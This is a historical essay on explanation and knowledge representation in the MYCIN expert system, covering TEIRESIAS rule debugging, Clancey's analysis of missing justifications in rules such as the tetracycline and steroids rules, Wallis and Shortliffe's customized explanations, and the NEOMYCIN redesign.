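TEIRESIAS looked for keywords rather than analysing grammar, and combined them with its expectations about what a rule on this subject would contain. Here it turned the two lines into four clauses, partly because it read the word "infection" in two senses. One of the unwanted clauses required a hospital infection, so the new rule would have failed for the patient who prompted it. TEIRESIAS then translated its LISP version back into English for approval, so the expert could see the mistakes and correct them with a simple editor. At one point he deleted the wrong clause and had to restore it.

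TEIRESIAS then made a suggestion that began "I hate to criticize, Dr. Davis". Most rules that concluded an organism's category and mentioned the culture site and the infection also mentioned where the organism had entered the body. TEIRESIAS offered to add a clause about the point of entry, and the expert accepted. The program filled in the gut because the expert had given that answer for this patient, and the rule had to apply to the patient to fix the fault. TEIRESIAS also offered to add a conclusion about the organism's identity, since most rules about category had one, but the expert declined.

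TEIRESIAS stored the result as Rule 383 and reran the consultation with the saved answers. *Pseudomonas* disappeared, and *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* joined *E. coli* on the list. Rule 383 corrected all three errors by establishing the category. Rule 184 then failed, and another rule, which had failed before for lack of a category, now added the two missing organisms.

### Rule models

The suggestion about the point of entry came from a rule model, a summary that TEIRESIAS generated from a group of existing rules. Each model listed the rules it summarized, the attributes that usually appeared in their "if" and "then" halves, and the attributes that tended to appear together. TEIRESIAS found these regularities with simple thresholds.

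The models formed trees. The top model in the tree for category covered every rule that concluded anything about category. Separate models below it covered the rules that asserted a category and the rules that denied one, and models below those covered particular categories. When someone added a rule to the set, TEIRESIAS recalculated the relevant models, so the expert never had to write one and might not know they existed.

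The clause that TEIRESIAS suggested makes medical sense because the Enterobacteriaceae live mostly in the gut, so an organism that entered the blood from there is more likely to belong to that family. The rule model did not contain this reason, only the fact that the attributes occurred together. It would have been the same if the rules' authors had mentioned the point of entry out of habit. *Conclusions* accurately describes the models as abstracts of "syntactic regularities". Such a model could reveal an omission that departed from custom, but not a mistake that all the authors had made.

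The finished Rule 383 is an example of this, because its three clauses check the type of infection, the culture site and the point of entry, but not the organism's stain or shape. The Enterobacteriaceae are gram-negative rods, and Rule 050, which had been on the screen a little earlier, requires both properties. As printed, Rule 383 would support Enterobacteriaceae with a certainty factor of 0.8 for a round, gram-positive organism from the gut, unless another rule had already settled the category with certainty. Rerunning the case could not have revealed this problem, because this patient's organism was a gram-negative rod.

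Before storing a rule, TEIRESIAS asked the rule's author for a reason. Davis added this step because experts on the project had sometimes been astonished by an old rule and wondered why anyone had written it. The reason stored with Rule 383 is that MYCIN had failed to conclude the category, which let Rule 184 reach a wrong identity. This would help a later reader understand why the rule exists, but it does not justify the rule.

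### Explanation as a replay

TEIRESIAS could guide the search for an error because MYCIN had recorded its run. Davis treated a replay of that record as an explanation. In *Explanation*, he says this assumes that a recap of a program's actions can explain them if it has the right level of detail, and that the user has some framework in which the actions make sense. For MYCIN, the level was the individual rule and the framework was the tree of goals.

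Davis illustrates the right level of detail for an explanation with a chess program. If the program said only that it had picked the best move, the user would learn nothing about how it chose, and if it listed every processor operation, the user would lose sight of the game. The explanation must also account for everything the program does, which is difficult if its steps have hidden side effects.

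He expected the approach to fail for several kinds of program. A recap of the arithmetic from an electrical circuit analysis would teach little physics, because the reader would have to work out what each number meant. A large program running many processes in parallel might need an interpretation simpler than its actual steps. A diagnostic program based on Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, could not give a physician a comprehensible account at any level of detail, because physicians do not normally reason that way. He concluded that designers had to plan for explanation from the start.

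He thought that MYCIN met the conditions because its form of inference was familiar and its rules came from experts who were trying to formalise what they knew, though he had not tried to prove this. He also admitted in a footnote that some explanations were cryptic because some rule writers had ordered the clauses so that MYCIN would pursue particular facts first. Nothing in the system marked those rules, so the tree of goals only partly explained the order in which MYCIN did things.

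When accuracy and ease of understanding conflicted, Davis put accuracy first, because a debugging tool that hid MYCIN's less impressive behaviour would be useless. He resisted the desire to "dress things up just a bit", so he showed more than the English version of a rule. For example, a physician could take MYCIN's stock phrase "not known with certainty" to include a category that was not known at all. When a physician asked HOW about a clause containing it, TEIRESIAS added the numerical test, a certainty of at least 0.2 and below 1.0.

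He also wrote a separate answer for the standard questions that MYCIN asked before any rule needed the answers. If a physician asked why MYCIN had requested the site of a culture, TEIRESIAS replied that this was one of two standard facts about a culture and listed its likely uses. It called a use "very important" or "significant" according to how many rules mentioned the fact for that purpose. The first part of this answer accurately gives the reason MYCIN asked, but the ranking, like a rule model, comes from counting rules.

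To let users adjust the amount of detail, Davis gave each rule a length,

−log CF

where CF is the rule's certainty factor. With natural logarithms, a rule at 1.0 has length 0, a rule at 0.9 has length 0.11 and a rule at 0.3 has length 1.20. TEIRESIAS scaled the distance from the current question to the top goal to 10, so a physician who typed WHY 4 climbed about two-fifths of the way in one answer. Davis admitted that the formula had no formal justification, since certainty factors are not probabilities, and that it ignored what the user already knew. It also treated every definite rule as trivial. In his own example, the rule of length 0 accepts a culture site as a site of infection only if the specimen is less than seven days old, and a student might well ask why seven.

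### The questions a replay could not answer

Davis identified questions that MYCIN could not answer by replaying its rules. His example is a rule that if a gram-negative rod from a hospital infection can grow with or without oxygen, there is weak evidence (0.2) that it is *Pseudomonas*. A novice might ask why that is true. The reason is that some bacteria are common in hospitals, but MYCIN did not represent this fact. Davis recognised that such questions could go on forever and a program has to stop somewhere, but MYCIN could not answer even the first. It also could not explain why it had asked one question instead of another, or why at that moment.

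In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1981) credits Davis, whose thesis on TEIRESIAS dates from 1976, with having already pointed out the two gaps that Clancey analyses: MYCIN lacked justifications for its rules and knowledge about planning. Davis also suggested that an explanation need not follow the program's steps. People often describe a solution differently from the way they found it, because solving a problem can reveal a shorter argument. Such explanations would be more flexible, he wrote, but would need a separate basis.

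The missing reasons mattered less to an expert correcting MYCIN than to a student. The expert in Davis's session already knew why gut bacteria turn up in the blood. He needed to know that MYCIN had no category for the organism, that Rule 184 had fired for that reason, and which rules might have supplied the category. The first clause of Rule 184 depends on what MYCIN has failed to determine rather than on anything about the patient. A smoother medical account that omitted this clause would have hidden the fault. When Clancey used the same explanation facility to teach medical students, he was surprised by how little it helped them.

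Even for debugging, a record of the rules was not always enough. If the fault lay in the interpreter, the expert could only report, as a last resort, that the answer was wrong but he could find no error in the reasoning. The missing justifications also caused trouble. Clancey reports that people found MYCIN's rules difficult to modify if they had not written them. Someone who inherited Rule 383 would find three clauses, Davis's name, a date and a note about Rule 184, and would need their own medical knowledge to judge whether the missing clauses on stain and shape were an oversight.

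## The tetracycline rule and the missing reasons behind rules

Medical students needed the reasons behind a rule even more than someone who inherited Rule 383, and they were less able to work them out alone. In the late 1970s Clancey built GUIDON, a program that taught students to diagnose infections by discussing cases with them, using MYCIN's rules as its subject matter. GUIDON could show a student which rules applied to a case, but it could not justify them. Clancey recalls in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that he and his colleagues had thought they were merely "applications engineers", because specialists had supplied the rules and MYCIN could already explain how it used them.

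Clancey had met the same difficulty himself. He joined the project in January 1975, and in April he wrote an essay asking why the tetracycline rule was so hard to understand. The rule forbids tetracycline, an antibiotic, for any patient under 8 years old. (Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, gives the age as 7.) He knew what all the words meant, but not why the rule was correct. The reason takes several steps:

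1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug binds in the child's growing bones, a process called chelation.
3. The permanent teeth turn black.
4. Black teeth are an undesirable change to the body.
5. The physician should therefore not give the drug.

MYCIN's rule went straight from the child's age to rejecting tetracycline. MYCIN did not store the steps in between, which combine some chemistry with a social judgment about teeth. If a physician asked why it had rejected the drug, it could accurately cite the patient's age and the rule, but it could not explain the concern about teeth.

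The gap made Clancey wonder whether MYCIN understood the rule and, if not, in what sense it was reasoning. At the time, he labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He later decided that the label should have described them as the team's representations of what its physicians knew.

### What the steroids rule left out

Clancey's fullest example concerns a patient called J. Smith. MYCIN asks whether Smith is a compromised host, which means someone with weakened defences against infection. The user types WHY three times and gets three answers:

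- MYCIN wants to know whether Smith is immunosuppressed. By Rule 343, if he is not a compromised host, he is definitely not immunosuppressed.
- It wants to know this in order to determine whether he has received corticosteroids, which are anti-inflammatory drugs. By Rule 395, if he is not immunosuppressed, he has definitely not received them.
- It wants to know about the steroids in order to determine which organisms are causing his infection. This is the purpose of Rule 543, the steroids rule.

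Under Rule 543, if the infection is meningitis (an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord), only circumstantial evidence is available, the meningitis is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, then there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

The user answers no to the original question, and MYCIN concludes that Smith has not had steroids without asking about them. When the user later asks how it reached this conclusion, MYCIN correctly cites Rule 395. But the three WHY answers run in the opposite direction to cause and effect. Steroids suppress the immune system, which makes the patient a compromised host. MYCIN infers the absence of the cause from the absence of the effect, which saves a question. A student could follow every step without learning that steroids weaken the patient's defences,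 or why a weakened patient might have *E. coli* in particular.

The shortcut also depends on the user's knowledge. If a physician did not think of steroids as a reason to call a patient a compromised host, MYCIN would record with certainty that the patient had not received them. Rule 543 would then fail, and the explanation would still match the steps MYCIN had followed.

Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds, and Rule 543 lacked all of them:

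- *Support knowledge* is the reason a rule holds. Steroids impair the immune response, which leaves the patient open to infection by the Enterobacteriaceae, bacteria that normally live in the body.
- *Structural knowledge* is the classification of findings and diseases. Steroids are one of several medications that compromise the host, and the organisms in the rule are gram-negative rods, which are among the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis.
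- *Strategic knowledge* is the plan for deciding what to pursue and when. The plan here is to look for anything that would widen the list of possible diagnoses, which is why a physician would ask about compromised hosts.

MYCIN lacked even basic structural knowledge, and its knowledge base never explicitly stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium. The rule models in TEIRESIAS did not fill the gap, because they recorded which attributes tended to occur together. To cover Rule 543 and others like it, Clancey wanted a general statement that anything compromising the host in bacterial meningitis suggests unusual organisms. Strategic knowledge mattered most to the order of MYCIN's questions, and support knowledge gave a student grounds for believing a rule.

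### Four kinds of justification

Rules differ in the kind of reason that stands behind them. Clancey found four kinds in MYCIN:

- *Identification*: the rule uses the properties of a class. A gram-negative rod that cannot grow in oxygen may be *Bacteroides* (0.6).
- *Cause*: the rule depends on a causal connection, either from a disease to its symptoms or, more often, from an earlier problem to a disease. The steroids and tetracycline rules are of this kind.
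- *World fact*: the rule uses common knowledge. A male patient is not pregnant, and a young man may be a military recruit who lives in crowded barracks where disease spreads easily.
- *Domain fact*: the rule follows from a medical definition. If a patient swallowed a drug that the gut absorbs poorly, he has not received it adequately, because an adequate dose has to reach a high enough level in the body.

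For identification, world fact and domain fact rules, Clancey thought stating the property, fact or definition was enough. Rule 009 is an identification rule, so by this standard a student who asks about it only needs to hear that *Neisseria* are round and gram-negative. This would justify the rule's conclusion, but not its certainty of 0.8.

Causal rules need more explanation, and the explanation may not exist. Clancey adopted Szolovits and Pauker's (1978) classification of links by how well medicine understands them. In an empirical association, two things occur together, but nobody understands the process. In a complication, researchers know which causes which, but not under what conditions. Only a mechanism is well understood. Most of MYCIN's causal rules recorded complications, so medicine did not yet know part of what the system's explanations left out.

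### From a white blood cell count to *E. coli*

If a causal rule needs a longer explanation, someone has to choose which steps to add. Clancey's proposal was to make the rule more general. His example is the leukopenia rule, which uses a complete blood count, a standard laboratory test. If the count is available and the number of white cells is below 2.5 (in thousands), the infection may be due to *E. coli* (0.75), *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.5) or *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.5). The explanation climbs from the number to a broad idea and then comes back down:

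1. A white cell count below 2.5 is a sign of leukopenia, a shortage of white blood cells.
2. Leukopenia is a form of immunosuppression.
3. Immunosuppression makes the patient a compromised host.
4. A compromised host is prone to infection by bacteria that normally live in the body.
5. Such bacteria include the gram-negative rods and the Enterobacteriaceae.
6. *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas* and *Klebsiella* are examples.

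MYCIN had no term for leukopenia, because the rule's author used the white cell count directly. The rule language also had no way to label relationships. The rule's first clause, that a complete blood count is available, is a screening clause that keeps MYCIN from asking for one component of a test that nobody has done. MYCIN could have stored a rule that there is no white cell count without a complete blood count, but not the reason, which is that the white cell count is part of the complete blood count. Other screening clauses rest on different relationships. One rule checks that the patient is over 17 before asking about alcoholism, which relies on a social assumption, and another asks about surgery before neurosurgery, which is a type of surgery.

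Clancey expected readers to be surprised that broader concepts made the leukopenia rule clearer, since in chemistry a deeper explanation usually means finer detail, such as the properties of atoms. He argued that someone trying to understand the rule first wants to know what part a low white cell count plays in an infection, and pictures the infection almost as a war between the body and invaders. The idea of a compromised host fits that picture because the body's defences are down. Clancey admitted that the term is a label for a causal pattern that nobody understands well. Finer detail, such as how steroids change the immune system, answers a later question.

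The general version would also spare a student from memorising two unrelated lists, because the steroids rule and the leukopenia rule both pass through immunosuppression and point to the same organisms. The pattern explains the choice of organisms, but nothing in the six steps explains why *E. coli* has a certainty of 0.4 in one rule and 0.75 in the other.

Rule 500 uses the protein level in the cerebrospinal fluid, which surrounds the brain, to judge which type of meningitis a patient has. It divides the level into five ranges and assigns 18 certainty factors. An expert described the same rule to Clancey in one sentence: below 40 he thinks of a virus, and above 100 he thinks of bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis. More generally, he said, a low value suggests a short illness and a high value a severe or long one. His most general explanation was that infection in the membranes affected by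 meningitis stimulates protein production. MYCIN could print all 18 numbers but none of these statements. Clancey pointed out that a physician new to MYCIN would need such an explanation before trying to change the rule's table.

### Explaining a rule by the course of an infection

Clancey tested the idea with a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. He gave the program a description of the standard course of a bacterial infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. The program explained a rule by restating its clauses as evidence for one or more of these steps.

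Rule 535, for example, links alcoholism to meningitis caused by *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (certainty factor 0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2). Of its five clauses, three only establish that the rule is relevant, by checking that the patient has bacterial meningitis and that the evidence is circumstantial. A fourth screens out children by age. The program removed these four clauses, leaving alcoholism, and printed two reasons for the link. An alcoholic may breathe secretions into the lungs, which lets in organisms from the mouth and throat, and is also a compromised host, so more susceptible to infection.

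The explanation omits some steps, so the reader must already know that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat, and that it reaches the brain's membranes from the lungs through the blood. Clancey found this typical, because the conditions of a rule usually supply evidence for a single step, and physicians assume the others. It also matches their habit of calling such facts "predisposing factors".

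In the rules that still had more than one clause after this pruning, Clancey could always identify one main finding, and the other clauses limited when it counted as evidence. For example, a rash of tiny bleeding spots normally suggests *Neisseria*, but the rule applies only if the patient does not have leukaemia, which can cause the same rash.

The program could produce these explanations because Clancey had supplied information about what the clauses were for and how each fact related to the course of an infection. MYCIN used none of that information to reach its conclusions. The output therefore gave good medical reasons for Rule 535 but did not show how MYCIN had diagnosed anyone, and in this respect it was a reconstructive explanation.

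### Two senses of "compiled"

Researchers often described rules like MYCIN's as compiled knowledge. The metaphor comes from programming, where a compiler turns a program into a form that runs efficiently but is hard for people to read. It suggests that an expert once worked through all the steps from evidence to conclusion, then condensed them into a rule that left out the reasoning.

Clancey thought most of the rules had not come about in this way. When the team asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not. Others answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they consciously took. He gives no count of the physicians or the rules, so this is an impression from interviews, though it fits his account of why the steps were missing. Tetracycline affects growing bones in every young child, so nobody has to check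 for this effect in each case, and a rule that skips the step gives the same advice.

Clancey therefore kept the word "compiled" but changed its meaning. The 1981 version of his article called the rules compiled in the sense that they could be expanded into smaller steps. The later version adds that they were patterns that had evolved to deal with ordinary problems by leaving out unnecessary steps. Some rules were exceptions, such as the leukopenia rule. Whoever wrote it probably knew the word "leukopenia", and Clancey suspected that the style of rule-writing had discouraged such concepts even where they would have been useful.

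MYCIN's program did not contain the fact that tetracycline binds in bone, or any other part of the rule's justification. An explanation that gave only the age and the rule was therefore medically incomplete, but it did not conceal any reasoning the program had done. Hiding the 0.2 cut-off was different, because the program applied it and it could change the advice. If MYCIN had said it rejected tetracycline to protect the child's teeth, it would have given the physician a better reason but a false account of what the program did.

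Clancey doubted that rewriting the rules to include the missing steps would work for diagnosis. Many steps in an infection cannot be observed directly. A physician often infers how an organism entered the body from the diagnosis, so a program that needed to know the entry point first could not proceed. He thought physicians use the causal account when something is odd or to check a finished diagnosis. If *Streptococcus viridans*, which normally lives in the mouth, turns up in the heart, a physician may ask about recent dental work. He concluded that a single set of rules might not both diagnose efficiently and represent how disease works, so support knowledge would have to exist alongside the rules and partly duplicate them.

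### When to break a rule

MYCIN performed well without any of this knowledge, but Clancey uses the tetracycline rule to argue that the missing reasons matter outside the classroom too. Suppose a child has an infection that could be fatal. Tetracycline would not kill the child, so a physician may have to prescribe it and accept blackened teeth. The physician can break the rule deliberately because he knows what it protects against.

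MYCIN could not weigh the decision in this way, because a rule that mentions only the patient's age does not show how serious the harm is. A rule against a drug that could stop a patient's breathing might look the same. A paediatrician who reads the explanation will already know about the teeth, but a physician who lacks this knowledge learns only that the patient is too young, and cannot judge whether the case justifies an exception. Some of MYCIN's users were probably in this position, since they had no specialist to ask.

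The age limit also looked sharper than it was to anyone who didn't know the reason for it. Someone who knows that the rule protects developing teeth can see that a child one week short of the limit is in much the same situation as a child one week past it.

Sometimes the rules fail altogether. Clancey describes cases of meningitis from *Coccidioides*, a fungus of California's San Joaquin Valley, that appeared unexpectedly in the San Francisco Bay Area. Physicians would expect such patients to have travelled to the valley, but newspapers reported that freak winds had carried the organism to them. A human expert could reconcile this with how the disease develops, which had not changed. Clancey used the example to argue that programs like MYCIN could do only part of an expert's job.

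Missing concepts also made the rules vaguer as the rule set grew. MYCIN used the term "significance" for whether an organism deserved treatment. Over time, rule authors stretched it to cover both evidence of an infection and evidence that a culture was not contaminated. The advice did not suffer, because each author only needed a link to something that influenced the result, but the rules became harder to understand and change.

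### Where a justification should stop

Giving the reasons behind a rule raises a problem that MYCIN avoided by giving none, because each reason can have a reason of its own. A student who hears that tetracycline binds in growing bone can ask which molecules are involved and under what conditions, and the explanation soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey pictured the support for a causal rule as a tree in which smaller steps could justify each step. The tree has no natural end, and the choice of which steps to show is arbitrary unless something outside the tree determines it.

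Clancey argues that how much an explanation needs to say depends on the listener, because an explanation satisfies people when it connects to concepts they already know. Most of MYCIN's rules against giving an antibiotic involve an unwanted change to the body, such as nausea, diarrhoea or sensitivity to light. A student who knows this pattern only needs to hear that tetracycline discolours the teeth, not why people dislike black teeth. The amount of detail also depends on the purpose, since a student who only has to remember the rule needs less than one who has to adapt it.

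The weakness of this answer is that a false explanation can also connect to familiar ideas. Medical students learned to remember that low glucose in the cerebrospinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis by imagining bacteria eating the glucose. Biological research had discredited this account. Clancey still thought it useful as a memory aid, but he added that people usually expect a justification to be accurate. The account could mislead a physician deciding whether an unusual patient is an exception, because it is plausible but describes the wrong mechanism.

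Clancey later became less confident that a rule had one correct justification. In his 1993 notes he wrote that he had originally seen support knowledge as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. He had since come to think that people can construct any number of reasons for or against a rule as circumstances change, and that a useful justification records what was wrong with the previous version. In hindsight, he would have given students MYCIN itself before building GUIDON, challenged them to find cases from the clinic on which it failed, and asked them to explain why.

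### Fitting the explanation to the user

If the right place to stop depends on the listener, the program needs information about the listener. GUIDON sorted its students into four levels, from beginner to expert. Jerold Wallis and Shortliffe tried a finer adjustment in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, which starts from a fault in one of MYCIN's answers. MYCIN recommended carbenicillin together with another antibiotic for *Pseudomonas* in the blood, but its rule did not mention that the two drugs strengthen each other's effect.

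Their prototype stored medical knowledge as a network of concepts, with rules linking causes to effects. The person building the network scored each concept separately for complexity and importance, and users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. The program then mentioned the concepts whose complexity lay between the user's rating and two points above it. If the user asked for more detail, the program raised the upper limit by another two points. It always included the first and last concepts in the chain, and any concept whose importance was at least two points above the user's rating.

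Their main example is a chain from overactive parathyroid glands, which control calcium in the blood, to kidney stones. The table shows which concepts the program mentioned to a user at level 3, to the same user after they asked for more detail, and to a user at level 6.

| Concept | Complexity | Importance | Level 3 | Level 3, more detail | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overactive parathyroid glands | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
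| More cyclic AMP (a signalling molecule) | 9 | 1 | No | No | No |
| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | No | No | Yes |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| High calcium in the blood | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| High calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | No | No | No |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

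When the program skipped a concept, it joined the ones on either side. At level 3, the explanation was that high calcium in the blood causes kidney stones, with no mention of the urine. This is less detailed but still true. The explanation at level 6 included calcium in the blood only because of its high importance score. By the same arithmetic, the explanation at level 7 would have left it out, although it is the central idea in the chain. A user at that level would probably fill it in, but the program relied on the user's self-rating and on scores that the system's builder had assigned.

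The prototype could also partly explain why a rule was uncertain, which MYCIN could not. One rule takes a high level of bilirubin in the fluid around an unborn baby as evidence that the baby's red blood cells are breaking down, which produces bilirubin. Asked why, the program explained how bilirubin gets from the baby's blood into the fluid. It added that reasoning back from the bilirubin level to its cause is less certain, because blood from the mother, released by an injury or an earlier test, can also raise the level. It found these other causes by looking up other rules that led to the same effect. It could not calculate the size of the uncertainty from the network, because that would require knowing how common each cause is, and such figures are rarely available. Wallis and Shortliffe thought it more realistic to take the number directly from an expert.

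Their paper gives sample dialogues but reports no trial with users. The program had no English interface, and the authors tidied up the users' questions for publication. They also simplified the kidney stone chain by leaving out the hormone's effect on the kidneys, which makes the body retain calcium and so works against the rise in urinary calcium. The program could only select from what its builder had put in, so a user at any level would have received a one-sided account.

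Unlike Clancey's program for the meningitis rules, the prototype reasoned with the causal rules it displayed. The steps it listed from the glands to the kidney stones could therefore both justify a conclusion and report how the program had reached it. This applied only to steps in the network. Where a link was too complicated to break down further, the builder attached a short written justification, such as the account of how bilirubin reaches the fluid. The program printed this text for users who needed it but did not reason with it.

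## The order of MYCIN's questions and the redesign as NEOMYCIN

MYCIN also could not explain why it asked its questions in the order it did. Clancey prints nine consecutive questions from a consultation about a patient with meningitis, and a chart matching the questions to the organisms they bear on:

| Question | What MYCIN asks about | Answer | Organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | Any surgery | Yes | (leads to question 32) |
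| 32 | Neurosurgery | No | *E. coli* |
| 33 | Crowded living conditions | No | *Neisseria meningitidis* |
| 34 | Alcoholism | No | *Diplococcus pneumoniae* |
| 35 | Infection caught in hospital | Yes | *Haemophilus influenzae* |
| 36 | Epiglottitis (swelling of the flap above the windpipe) | No | *Haemophilus influenzae* |
| 37 | Otitis media (middle ear infection) | No | *Haemophilus influenzae* |
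| 38 | Removal of the spleen | No | *Diplococcus pneumoniae* |
| 39 | Burns | Yes | *Pseudomonas* |

MYCIN asks about alcoholism, spends three questions on a different organism, and then returns to the earlier one to ask about the spleen. Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, contrasts this with the way people group related questions. (The chart simplifies a little, because the alcoholism rule also supports *E. coli*.)

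The jumps came from how the team had encoded the problem. The organisms that treatment should cover were all possible values of a single attribute, and the interpreter's goal was to determine that attribute, not to check any one organism. It tried the rules for that attribute in numerical order, which was the order in which the team had entered them. Rule 511 led to the question about neurosurgery, Rule 533 to crowding, Rule 535 to alcoholism and Rule 578 to burns. The steroids rule is Rule 543, so MYCIN would reach alcoholism before steroids unless steroids had already come up. There was no medical reason for this order. Clancey points out that if the team had made each organism a separate attribute, ordinary backward chaining would have focused on one at a time.

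A WHY answer did not mention any of this. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) prints MYCIN's answer to a WHY about crowding. MYCIN replies that the question will help to determine which organisms, other than those seen in the laboratory, might be causing the infection. It lists the clauses of Rule 533 that already hold and adds that if the patient lives in a crowded environment, there is weakly suggestive evidence (0.2) for *Neisseria meningitidis*. The answer correctly identifies the rule and the goal, but it would have been the same whether MYCIN had asked about crowding before or after alcoholism. MYCIN asked about crowding when it did because Rule 533 comes after Rule 511 and before Rule 535, and knowing that would not have told a physician anything about medicine.

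### A plan in the order of the clauses

The order of the rules was an accident, but rule authors chose the order of the clauses within a rule. In Rule 535, the three clauses that establish its relevance come first, with meningitis before bacterial meningitis, and the patient's age and alcoholism come last. Reordering the clauses would not change the rule's logical meaning, but if alcoholism came first, MYCIN could ask about drinking before it had established whether the patient had meningitis. Clancey calls the first three clauses context clauses, because they control when MYCIN considers the rule.

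The top-level rule, Rule 092, works in the same way. In the version Clancey analysed, it has three clauses: gather information about the patient's cultures and current drugs, determine whether the organisms in the cultures require treatment, and consider circumstantial evidence for other organisms. If MYCIN has done all this, it determines the best treatment. Clancey calls Rule 092 a task rule because it is a procedure written as an if-then statement.

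To find the plan that these rules produced together, Clancey listed the goals in the order in which MYCIN made a final decision about each:

1. Is there an infection?
2. Is it bacteraemia, cystitis (a bladder infection) or meningitis?
3. Are any of the cultures contaminated?
4. Do any good cultures show significant growth?
5. What is the organism's identity?
6. Is there an infection? (MYCIN settled this in step 1.)
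7. Is it meningitis? (MYCIN settled this in step 2.)
8. Is the meningitis bacterial?
9. Which specific bacteria should the treatment cover?

MYCIN checks for contamination before significance because at least one rule about significance mentions contamination, so it has to run all the contamination rules first. The first five steps concern organisms from the laboratory, and the last four concern possible organisms inferred from circumstantial evidence. Both parts move from the general to the specific, which Clancey calls top-down refinement. He thought this plan could be useful to a student even though it was not a complete model of how physicians think.

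MYCIN could follow the plan but not state it, because its rules did not record that bacterial meningitis is a kind of meningitis, or that the general question should come before the specific one. A physician who typed WHY when asked about crowding would see that MYCIN had already established meningitis and bacterial infection, but could not learn why it had established them in that order. A second WHY would display Rule 092, which listed the plan's broad stages as if they were ordinary conditions.

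Steps 1 to 9 are Clancey's reconstruction. He and his colleagues had to deduce the design by diagramming how the rules connected, and they spent many hours with the original authors working out what individual clauses were for. The original authors had evidently intended some of this order, but no record shows that anyone had written down the whole plan.

Other principles were scattered through the rules. Clancey and Letsinger point out in their 1981 paper *NEOMYCIN* that Rule 535 applies only when there is no laboratory evidence. A companion rule covers patients whose cultures do show organisms and gives alcoholism less weight. The principle is that circumstantial evidence still counts, but for less, when there is physical evidence. MYCIN contained about 40 such pairs of rules but no statement of the principle.

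MYCIN applied some rules about an attribute only when the other rules had left it unsettled. Under Rule 086, if the organism's use of oxygen is still unknown and the culture is more than two days old, the organism may be facultative or an obligate aerobe, which needs oxygen for at least part of its growth (0.5 each). The interpreter held this rule back until it had tried every ordinary rule about oxygen. Clancey restates the reasoning behind the rule as a general principle: if nothing has been observed, consider situations that have no visible signs. He doubted that a teacher would need to state such principles, since they are either common sense or hard to think about without an example.

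The hidden plan caused trouble when GUIDON, Clancey's teaching program, used MYCIN's conclusions to judge a student. In an example from Clancey's retrospective, a student suggests *Neisseria* for a 34-year-old patient and gives the patient's age as a reason. GUIDON replies that the age is not evidence for this conclusion. MYCIN does have a rule linking ages 15 to 55 with *Neisseria*, but it has not yet established the rule's other clauses, so it has drawn no conclusion from the age. GUIDON's answer matches MYCIN's reasoning at that moment, but it tells the student that a reasonable argument is wrong.

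### Meta-rules that ordered other rules

Davis had already given MYCIN meta-rules, which are rules about which other rules to use, or in what order. The interpreter used the meta-rules for a goal just before it tried the ordinary rules, and they also applied to that goal's subgoals.

Meta-Rule 002 applies to a patient with a pelvic abscess, a pocket of pus. If some of the available rules mention Enterobacteriaceae in their "if" half and others mention gram-positive rods, there is suggestive evidence (0.4) that MYCIN should try the Enterobacteriaceae rules first. This could change the order of the questions, basing it on medicine instead of on when somebody entered each rule.

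Clancey objected that Meta-Rule 002 controls the order without giving the reason for it. The rule omits both the general principle of considering common causes of a disorder first and the medical fact that Enterobacteriaceae cause pelvic infections more often than gram-positive rods do. Citing it would accurately explain why MYCIN had tried one group of rules first, but a student could not tell from it what to do for a lung infection.

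Clancey added that if every meta-rule were this specific, a separate one for each type of infection would apply the same principle without stating it. A student might work out the principle from enough examples, but the program could not explain it.

### What changed in NEOMYCIN

Clancey began redesigning the system with Reed Letsinger in 1980. They called the new system NEOMYCIN and intended it to give a new version of GUIDON a strategy to teach. Much of the strategy came from Tim Beckett, a physician known at Stanford as a good teacher, whose interviews and classes they taped. Beckett's advice often contained no medical terms. In one class he warned students against "leaving out the important things on top", meaning that they should consider the broad categories of disease before particular infections.

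MYCIN could work from the top down because the physician had already done much of the diagnosis. Before anyone consulted it about meningitis, someone had suspected the disease and ordered the tests. Students need to learn how to reach that point, so NEOMYCIN starts with complaints such as a headache and a stiff neck, and considers causes other than infection, including tumours and poisons. Checking every branch from the top would take too long with so many possibilities.

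NEOMYCIN separates its medical knowledge from its strategy. Much of that knowledge is a classification of diseases, from broad categories such as infection and trauma, through meningitis, to particular organisms. The classification includes groups that MYCIN left out, such as acute and chronic meningitis. Other parts of the knowledge base link findings to diseases and causes to effects.

The strategy consists of tasks, such as testing a hypothesis or collecting general information, each with an ordered set of meta-rules for carrying it out. By 1983 there were 30 tasks and 74 meta-rules, none of which mentioned medicine. Clancey later used the same approach in a program that diagnosed faults in iron castings.

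While it works, the program maintains a differential, which is a physician's term for the list of diseases under consideration. A diagnosis proceeds roughly as follows:

1. The user enters the complaints. Some combinations trigger a hypothesis at once, as a headache with a stiff neck triggers meningitis.
2. The program looks up the classification from that hypothesis to see which broad categories are possible, and asks questions that separate them. Meta-Rule 397, for example, applies when two diseases on the differential differ in some feature, such as their location or how they develop over time. It tells the program to ask a question that distinguishes them.
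3. The program looks down the classification to refine the hypothesis into more specific diseases.
4. When it has no more questions about particular hypotheses, it asks general ones, such as whether the patient is taking any medicine.

New answers can change the differential at any point and send the program back to an earlier step.

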